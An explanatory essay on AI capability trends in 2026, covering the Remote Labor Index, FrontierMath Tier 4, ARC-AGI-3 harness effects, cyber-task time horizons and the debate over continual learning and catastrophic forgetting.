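Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* covers a wide range of work, with 240 projects from 358 freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders compare the AI system's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

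When the index launched, the best system completed 2.5% of its projects acceptably, or about six. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Fable 5 (fewer than forty projects), 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

On RLI, which tests freelance work, a model's success rate doesn't fall as projects get longer, unlike on OSWorld 2.0, so length can't be the main obstacle. Models finish some digital art and coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. The early successes were concentrated in a few areas, including sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. One would expect this unevenness if models lacked different tools and training tasks for each kind of work.

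The set-up changed along with the models. Scale AI originally allowed $30 of computing per project. The newer runs allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, and up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised the work until it found no more faults or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this critic improved results, but it doesn't report how the new models would have done under the original set-up. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore comes from closing gaps in effort and computing, and some from better models.

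RLI leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to clients, and anything that takes a long time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in RLI and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole digital professions. AI could be far behind at customer service and tutoring, for example, without this affecting its RLI score.

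### Who uses the models

Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. About 53% of the population were using it within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

That figure is a poor measure of reach for testing the exhaustion claim. A nurse who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails counts as a user, but that use may have no effect on how well AI can do anything specific to nursing. The figure also doesn't measure investment, and Christiano used "neglect" to mean a shortage of investment. Stanford HAI reports that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025 but that much of it went to a small number of countries, companies and deals, so many fields may still get little.

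### Specialised models in science

Some sciences still depend on specialized models. Epoch AI warns that such a model may score low on the ECI even if it is very capable in its domain. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. DeepMind's GraphCast forecasts the weather, and TabPFN, which began at the University of Freiburg, predicts missing values in tables. A general language model could use any of these as a tool, but its ability to discuss proteins or storms doesn't give it the same predictive skill.

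All three use methods that had already worked in other fields. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and learned from known protein structures and sequences. GraphCast is a neural network trained on decades of reconstructed weather, and TabPFN is a transformer trained on artificial tables. So for the most part, they are existing general methods trained on different data, and a language model lags behind them because it lacks that data. But AlphaFold 2 also has new components for handling geometry and evolutionary relationships, so its gain, like AlphaGo's, came from both old and new methods.

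Protein structure prediction does not easily fit the neglect explanation. Research groups had competed in a regular public contest since 1994, yet AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round by a wide margin. The reason may be that the field had many researchers but was short of money and compute, since few groups had the engineers and hardware of a large AI laboratory. This is a reasonable reply, but it would be more convincing if someone had made it before the 2020 contest.

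Robotics has a larger data gap. The web has plenty of writing and video about folding towels, but very little of it records the forces and joint movements that a robot needs to learn. Somebody has to collect that data with real robots or build simulations good enough to replace them. RLI excludes physical labour, and driving is the only real-world physical activity in METR's comparison of trends, so neither provides much evidence of how far general models have come with robots. Strong results on office work are weak evidence that robotics has caught up too.

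### The gaps that are still open

Effort gaps remain in long computer jobs and in freelance design, where new harnesses have recently produced large gains from existing models. These gaps are the easiest to close suddenly, because a harness takes far less time and money to build than a new foundation model. They may also be short-lived, because other developers can copy a good design once it is public, and *LongHorizon-Harness* already works with several companies' models.

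A field that can use somebody else's foundation model needs less training compute of its own, but it still has to afford running the model. On OSWorld 2.0 in June, Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and completed 20.6% of the jobs. That is roughly $350 per completed job, which is a lot for 1.6 hours of office work. Simular, a company that helped create the benchmark, has since claimed 28.25% completion at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed job. If that holds up, the compute gap is closing quickly. Extra running time doesn't always help. GPT-5.5 completed about as many jobs with 150 steps as with 500.

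Data gaps are the largest and will probably last longest. They are widest in robotics and other work that leaves few digital records, but they also affect design work whose quality a program can't check. Client-facing jobs probably have the same problem, because their results depend on how another person responds. General models have reached these fields only in that they can talk about them. Most of the remaining catch-up there should therefore be gradual, unless skills transfer from other fields or somebody builds a good enough simulation or automated judge. So the premise that general models now reach every field is wrong as stated, though the remaining catch-up may produce fewer sudden gains than the example of computer Go would suggest.

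## When a sudden benchmark rise is a catch-up jump

A steep rise on one test can happen without any field catching up, because steadily growing general ability may have just reached the level needed to solve most of the test's questions. The rise may also come from training on that kind of task or from a better harness, either of which can close a gap between fields. Judging whether catch-up gains will end therefore depends partly on telling these causes apart.

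### Steady ability and sudden scores

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's general capability, its ECI, to its expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ECI, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope a sets how quickly the score changes around that difficulty. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because scores must stay between 0 and 100%, steady growth in C produces an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at first, then climbs, then flattens again near the top.

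The log-odds of a score, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), rise in a straight line as C rises, which makes it easy to work out how long the climb takes. Epoch AI's fitted slope for ARC-AGI, an older benchmark of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, is 0.21. Epoch AI also finds that the best ECI has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. So for a rise from 5% to 95%:

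- change in log-odds = 2.94 − (−2.94) ≈ 5.89
- ECI points needed = 5.89 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 28
- time = 28 ÷ 14 = 2 years

The middle of the climb is faster. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points, or eleven months. Growth in general ability never sped up, but someone who looked only at the scores might think AI had suddenly learned to solve these puzzles.

Scores on other benchmarks rise much more slowly. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise would take 74 points, or more than five years. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes the difference to how much the questions vary in difficulty. When they are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability makes most of them solvable at once, whereas models solve a more varied set gradually.

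But a steep slope doesn't rule out targeted work, because Epoch AI estimates the slope from the scores themselves. If every developer started training on one kind of task at about the same time, scores on it would climb faster as ECI rose, and the fitted slope would be steeper. The catching up would then look like an ordinary property of the benchmark.

### Adding training and harnesses

One can extend the formula by treating targeted training and the harness as bonuses to a model's ability on one test, t and h, both in ECI points:

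score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C + t + h − D)))

A score depends on the sum of C, t and h, so one score isn't enough to separate them. The harness is the easiest to isolate, because one can run the same model with two harnesses and compare the scores. To find t, one has to compare models with the same general ability and look for those that do better on the test.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on the coding test. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things.

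They also tested whether developers inflate scores on the benchmarks they advertise. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one leading laboratory had published a result on it, then estimated each model's ability separately from the optimized-for benchmarks and from the rest. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher on average. That is two to three months of progress at their estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But a laboratory can publish a score without training for the test, and an average over many models would hide one company's effort to raise its scores in one field.

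Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scores models in single fields. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is as good at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The index can help identify a model that is unusually strong in one field, but it can't show a whole field catching up. Epoch AI rescales each field's index to match the general one, which would remove any gain in mathematics shared by every developer's models.

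### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems that take a specialist researcher several hours to several days. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

Two of Epoch AI's data points, from an earlier version of the easier tiers, give a rough slope for this kind of problem. GPT-5 nano scored 8% with an ECI of 138.8, and GPT-5 mini scored 19% with an ECI of 142.0. In log-odds, that is a gain of 0.99 over 3.15 points, or about 0.31 per point. If Tier 4 has the same slope:

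- change in log-odds = 3.71 − (−2.94) = 6.65
- ECI points needed = 6.65 ÷ 0.31 ≈ 21
- time at 14 points a year ≈ 18 months

The actual climb was about four months faster. Fitting it exactly would require a slope of 0.41 instead of 0.31, which is a plausible difference for an estimate based on two small models.

Changes to the problems explain part of the difference. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Suppose, at the extreme, that no model could have solved any of the 19 corrected or removed problems in 2025. A score of 5% on all 50 problems would then mean 2.5 correct out of 31 sound ones, or 8%, and the expected climb would shorten from 18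 months to 17.

A single problem also matters a lot near the top of the scale. Epoch AI has published two of the remaining 43 problems and normally scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% is probably 40 out of 41. One more mistake would have lowered the score to 95.1% and the expected time by another two months. With uncertainties of this size, a four-month lead isn't good evidence of a jump.

The record also rose in stages. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, up from a previous best of 19%, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By June, GPT-5.5 had reached about 75%, but on the corrected problems. If 19 of the original problems really were unanswerable, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 60% on the new set, so the apparent leap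 between those two models may be mostly due to the change of test.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, so its models could have been trained on them. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see, and GPT-5.2 Pro had shown a similar pattern. Access to the answers therefore doesn't seem to have inflated these scores. OpenAI could still have trained its models on other hard mathematics, which this comparison couldn't detect.

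One company can catch up very quickly in a field without the field as a whole doing so. The clearest catch-up on Tier 4 was Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% by June. With a slope of 0.31, that rise should have taken ten months to a year, depending on how one allows for the corrected problems. Claude models had a record of strong coding and weak mathematics, so Anthropic had an unusually large gap to close. OpenAI's models were already well ahead, so the best score rose only from about 75% to 88%.

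### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain by steady growth. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, released the benchmark in March 2026. It consists of games played on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. The player has to work out what the actions do, which object it controls and how to win, and use those discoveries in later levels.

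*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, reports a best score of 0.5% in its April revision. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the benchmark's launch, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC-AGI-3's rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a change of 5.81 in log-odds. At FrontierMath's slope of 0.31, that rise would have taken about 16 months, and at the original ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, about 24 months. Matching the actual rise requires a slope of at least 0.83, four times the original ARC-AGI's.

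But the formula assumes that a score behaves like the share of tasks solved, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't work that way. For each level that an AI system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with a human baseline and squares the ratio:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If a person needs ten actions and the AI system takes 100, it gets 1% for that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that taking twice as many actions as the person earns only 25% of the credit. Internal reasoning doesn't lower the score, however much the system does. An AI system that finished every level with four times the human number of actions would score about 6%. If it then halved its actions, it would score 25% without solving anything new.

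Squaring could therefore make scores rise very steeply, but it seems to have mattered less than ARC Prize expected. The foundation had thought that AI systems might solve the games but need far more actions than people. It found that a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game's rules, so most of its score depends on how many levels it can complete.

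The order of the levels matters more. A player has to pass each level to reach the next, and later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), which also says that the 25 public games have 183 levels, or about seven each. To see the effect, suppose that level seven counts seven times as much as level one, with the others in proportion, and that a model has the same chance p of passing each level it reaches, always with human efficiency. Its expected score is:

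score = (p + 2p² + 3p³ + … + 7p⁷) ÷ 28

An 11% chance per level gives a score of 0.5%, and a 91% chance gives about 63%. Applying the logistic formula to the per-level chance instead of the final score cuts the expected time from 16–24 months to 12–18. The weights are a guess, but even after this adjustment, scores rose at least twice as fast as steady growth would predict.

ARC Prize describes Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". A jump in general ability would explain the result, but the ECI shows little sign of one. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts the model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the usual 14. The index may be slow to register a jump when a model has nearly maxed out many of its component tests, because a perfect score doesn't show how much more the model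 could do. But an extra six months or more of general progress should still have had some visible effect on the index.

Sudden changes in the pace of AI progress are hard to detect reliably. Ho and colleagues simulated a world in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed. With realistic amounts of noise, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no speed-up, on average.

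### Same model, different harness

On the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed for it. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarise long histories so that they fit in its working memory.

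| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter harness than with reasoning set to maximum in the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

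OpenAI had found the same problem in July with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text that a model produces).

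Replacing the harness raised Sol's score by 1.40 in log-odds, equivalent to four to six months of frontier progress at the slopes used above. It raised Astra's score at maximum reasoning by 3.73, or ten to fifteen months, though this figure is less precise because small differences in scores near 100% change the log-odds a lot. So a new harness can raise a score by as much as a year of model improvements.

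Whether this counts as catching up depends on what people could already do with the model. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex, so Sol's users had them before they were used in the benchmark. The tripled score shows how much the official harness had lowered Sol's results, but is little evidence of any new ability. ARC Prize has a reasonable defence, since it wants to compare all models under the same minimal conditions and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with them.

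Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look much faster than it was. The Next Web found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness on the games that ARC Prize reserves for official tests. On a fair comparison, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

That is still a large rise, and the harness can't explain it. Astra's notes may explain part of it. In the Standard harness, it recorded objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code it invented, which ARC Prize found more precise than other models' notes. A model that takes good notes loses less when the harness deletes its reasoning. Astra's note-taking could come from general improvement or from training on similar games, and the published scores are consistent with either. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* points to another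 possible cause, arguing that the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3 is making spatial sense of a grid of numbers and that planning matters less. Developers might be able to fix such a narrow weakness quickly without making a model much better at anything else.

### Cyber tasks

Breaking into computer systems is a better test of the exhaustion claim than puzzle games, because general models had been improving at it for some time, so a jump can be compared with an earlier trend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' time horizons on security tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that these horizons doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

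Before that, cyber skills had roughly kept pace with general ability. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI estimated that a five-point gain corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to AISI's 4.7 months. So the two models seem to have pulled ahead in one field while the general index kept rising at a steady rate.

It is uncertain how far ahead the two models are, because AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks in its suite take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI says it is too early to tell whether the two results are a one-off or the beginning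 of a faster trend.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 security benchmarks, including some newer and harder ones. On this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. Mythos Preview was clearly much better at this than earlier models.

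Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI warns that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, which suddenly put much more computing power into the search. In curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

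The neglect explanation would predict that contrast. The new model added little where people had already searched hard with AI, while elsewhere the number of discoveries rose sharply when money and attention arrived. Curl is only one program, and an unusually well-checked one. But the surge may well be partly a catch-up in effort, in a field where capable general models had been available for months.

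### How big these jumps are

Tier 4 results were about four months ahead of the gains expected from steady growth, Mythos Preview's results on cyber tasks were about seven months ahead, and ARC-AGI-3 results were six to eighteen months ahead. All three fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, while computer Go was about ten years ahead. The frontier was moving so fast in 2026 that even a large gain in ability amounted to only a few months of progress.

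ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest candidate for a catch-up jump inside a field that general models had already reached. Language models had been solving grid puzzles for years, but before March 2026 nobody could measure or train for performance on these games. Afterwards, developers had 25 public games to study and a well-known score to improve. If Christiano is right that technology can change very quickly in features nobody has been trying to improve, we should expect a fast rise in this situation.

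The way people build benchmarks makes such rises more common. ARC Prize deliberately looks for the "residual gap" between AI and human abilities, and a test that current models already pass is of little use. New benchmarks therefore tend to test whatever AI is worst at relative to its general ability, where a little targeted work can improve results the most. People who follow AI mainly through new benchmarks will keep seeing sudden catch-up gains as long as benchmark builders can find such weaknesses, even if such gains have ended in the fields most people care about.

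## Learning from experience after deployment

Some weaknesses appear in every field because all general models share them. One is that a model normally stops learning when its developer releases it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) noticed this when he used language models to help write essays. The first few paragraphs a model suggested would be bad, and its suggestions improved after he rewrote them and showed it the result, but the improvement was gone by the next session. His human editors, by contrast, had become extremely good by noticing many small things over time.

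A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. At release, the developer freezes the weights and runs the same ones for everybody. Within a conversation, the model can also pick up a rule or a preference from its context, the text so far. This in-context learning leaves the weights unchanged, so each new conversation starts from the same point.

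Continual learning, or lasting improvement from experience after release, requires a system both to remember what it has learned and to revise it when new evidence arrives, according to a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). An AI assistant that remembers every office rule, including the ones the office has dropped, will keep making mistakes.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious remedy is to go on training the model while people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of old skills when a neural network trains on something new. It happens because many skills share the same weights. A made-up model with only two weights is enough to show it:

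output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Both weights start at 1. The old task is to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, and the model gets it right, since 1 + 1 = 2. The new task is to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on the new task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ where it was, because w₂ has no effect when its input is 0. So:

- new task: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3, which is right
- old task: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4, which used to be 2

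The model could have had both skills. With w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, it would have answered 3 and 2. Training didn't find those weights because nothing in the new data penalised mistakes on the old task. The old example would have penalised them if it had stayed in the training data.

Mixing in old examples is one way to reduce forgetting, but it takes more computing power. With nine old examples for each new one, the model has to process ten times as much data to learn the same new material. A real model has far more spare weights than this one, but it also has far more skills that it could lose, and its developer can't test them all after every update.

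### Four ways to keep what a model learns

The simplest way to let a deployed model use its experience is to give it a longer context. The software running the model keeps the full record of its work, and the model reads that record before each new step. But a standard transformer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so a context ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons. The context can also fill up quickly. If an agent produced 100,000 tokens in a working day, it would fill a million-token context in ten days. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call relying on long contexts an inefficient way to make up for missing long-term memory, and say that it fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

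Within those limits, it can work very well. GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3 by keeping more of its reasoning and history in context, which let it learn the rules as it played. But its weights didn't change, so nothing it learned would help another user's copy play the same game.

The second way is external memory, in which the model or its harness writes notes and stores them outside the model. Later, a search finds the relevant notes and adds them to the context. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* lists several forms already in use, including user profiles, instruction files that coding agents read at the start of each session, and compaction, which reduces hours of work to a summary of a few thousand tokens. Notes cost very little to store, and people can read and correct them.

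However, a note is useful only if it contains the lesson. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compares learning from notes to a saxophone class in which each student plays once, makes mistakes and leaves written instructions for the next. No beginner will play well on the first try just by reading the instructions, however good they become.

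ARC-AGI-3 gives a rough measure of how much is lost when a model keeps only notes. At maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points lower with only its own notes than with the harness that preserved its reasoning, even though its notes were unusually precise. The rules of a grid game are also fairly easy to write down, so notes would probably capture less of a skill that people find hard to put into words, such as editing for a particular audience.

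The third way is periodic retraining. The developer collects records of how people used the model, selects and grades the useful ones, trains on them, tests the result and releases a new version. This stores the lessons in the weights, so every user benefits, but only after a delay. If experience arrives steadily and a new version comes out every six months, the average lesson waits three months, plus the time for training and testing. With weekly updates, the average wait falls to three and a half days.

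The bigger problem is that some lessons matter in only one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with a biologist who had recently been deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answers that this laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that the next small task would need more training. Human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each part of their job.

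The fourth way is to update the weights during use. After a job, the system turns the record into training examples, calculates a change to the weights and applies it. Freezing the main weights and training a small add-on, such as a LoRA adapter, can limit the damage. For a grid of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers, a LoRA adapter represents the change as the product of two thin grids. If each is ten numbers wide, together they hold 2 × 10,000 × 10 = 200,000 numbers, or 0.2% as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but later updates can still overwrite what the adapter learned earlier.

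Calculating such updates usually takes a training run. A commenter on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, an article by the AGI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points to a faster method called Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. It trains a second network to produce the adapter directly from a document.

Personal weights can be expensive to run because AI chips are efficient when one set of weights serves many conversations at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to use the hardware fully. A large company could run that many on its own version of the weights, but one person with a private version might need over 100 times as much computing per answer. Small adapters could avoid much of this extra computing if they can store enough of what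 the model learns.

Updating a model during use can also make it worse. If it trains on its own mistakes, it may repeat them with more confidence, and Patel warns that users could deliberately teach it something malicious. Errors are easier to find and delete in a model's notes than when they are spread across millions of weights.

### How big the gap is

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure how close AI is to matching the abilities of a well-educated adult. They divided those abilities into ten groups, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for long-term memory storage. The tests in that group include recalling the plot of a film from last weekend, applying an accounting format agreed earlier in the week and repeating a shopping list.

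Perfect memory would raise GPT-5's total only from 57% to 67%, because every group has the same weight. This ten-point gain probably understates how much memory matters. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with averages that fall further when some scores are low. For example, the ordinary average of 100 and 0 is 50, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.

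The score of zero is also an old result, and it depends on what counts as part of the system. If a file of notes counts, the system could use it to repeat a shopping list. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects the later GPT-5.4 to do better in an agentic harness, especially on memory, but this is an informal judgment and he doesn't give a new score.

People disagree more about how much the gap matters. Patel estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that can't build up experience can't replace whole employees. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the problem was serious, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more hopeful. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi replies that even models stuck at roughly their 2025 level could transform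 the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

In reply, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the tasks Patel describes require a new kind of learning. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree. For Patel's podcast work, he thinks simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough. Nobody has made this easy to use, and he suspects developers have had easier improvements to make elsewhere.

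If Greenblatt is right, part of this apparent gap in methods is a gap in effort. Closing it would still produce a catch-up gain, but in many fields at once.

### Byrnes on imitation

Byrnes thinks the obstacle is much more fundamental. He told Liron, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that language models get their power mainly from imitating human text, although post-training complicates this account. In his article, he argues that imitation can't turn a model with frozen weights into a real continual learner.

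Byrnes's example uses a deep Q-network, a reinforcement-learning program that begins by playing the Atari game Breakout at random and improves over a million rounds of training. A second network is trained on this whole process to predict what the first will do, and then its weights are frozen. To keep imitating the first network as it continues to learn, the second would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing its own weights, which he considers impossible.

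The argument depends on how a transformer computes. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one during that pass. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most about 100 steps that depend on one another before it produces the next token. Learning may take millions of such steps, since each change to the weights builds on the last.

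Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on data without any trace of linear algebra, then given several textbooks on the subject in its context. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to someone who doesn't understand matrices, and the model would have to work through the whole chain of ideas again for every token. A student with the same books would take weeks or months to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she read, so the later chapters would start to make sense.

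One reader objects that a model can write notes to itself. Each new token can use the results of all the layers that produced the earlier ones, so 100 layers and 10,000 tokens allow up to a million sequential steps. Byrnes answers that the notes only make the textbook longer, and the model still has to understand it from scratch in a single pass. The reader thinks reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that its own early layers can use quickly, but admits that current models are bad at this.

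Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so this exchange can't settle much. Another reader cited a completed experiment from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. Researchers trained a network on records of another program learning a task, and the network then improved much faster than its teacher. Byrnes pointed out that the network had probably seen how the teacher played after the teacher had become good. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game boss can do it in two, but has learned how to beat that boss and may be no better at learning. The reader accepted this about the main graph. As a better test, Byrnes suggests ending the training records well before the teacher reaches its best level and seeing whether the imitator goes on to pass it.

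Even if Byrnes is right about all of this, his argument only rules out learning through context and notes, so retraining and weight updates remain possible routes. He says that when a program gathers new data and retrains the weights in a loop, the learning comes from that program and not from imitation, and his article leaves such systems aside. He separately doubts, though, that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. A third reader thinks the limit comes from the transformer itself and might be escaped by a design with the right kind of running memory, which would be a new general method.

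### Ten thousand copies

Patel argues that continual learning could be far more powerful for AI than for people, because AI copies might be able to share what they learn, while a person can't copy what they learn at work into anyone else's brain. If copies of one model did every kind of job and combined their experience, the model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks it might quickly become superintelligent without further improvement in its algorithms.

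Suppose 10,000 copies do the same kind of work. Each handles 20 jobs a day, as does a person who works 250 days a year:

- one person: 20 × 250 = 5,000 jobs a year
- all the copies: 20 × 10,000 = 200,000 jobs a day
- 200,000 ÷ 5,000 = 40 years of one person's work every day

But the model may learn much less from each job than a person does. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, gives the example that the copies might need 1,000 times as much data as a person. In that case, they would learn as much from 200,000 jobs as a person learns from 200, which is ten days' work for that person. The copies would still learn ten times as fast as one employee.

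This assumes that the ten-thousandth copy learns as many new things as the first. Patel doubts this and expects the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a lot from their work and the next 1,000 to learn less, perhaps following a power law. If total learning grew with the square root of the number of copies, 10,000 copies would learn only 100 times as much as one. With the same thousandfold handicap, together they would learn at a tenth of a person's speed. The case for a huge gain from pooling therefore depends heavily on how quickly the new learning from each additional copy declines, which nobody has measured.

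Pooling should help most with rare events. If a problem comes up once in 100,000 jobs, one person would see it about every 20 years, while the copies together would see it about twice a day. But pooling can't help with experience that nobody can repeat. The same co-author notes that one can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win a war.

The copies must also be able to combine what they have learned, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, which both start at 1. Two copies learn separately to multiply by four:

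- first copy: a = 4, b = 1, so a × b = 4
- second copy: a = 1, b = 4, so a × b = 4
- average of the two: a = 2.5, b = 2.5, so a × b = 6.25

Averaging the two copies' weights gives a wrong answer, even though each copy is right. Adding both changes to the original weights is even worse, because both weights become 4 and the model multiplies by 16. Patel accepts that merging separately updated weights may be harder than updating one user's weights, but expects developers to solve this.

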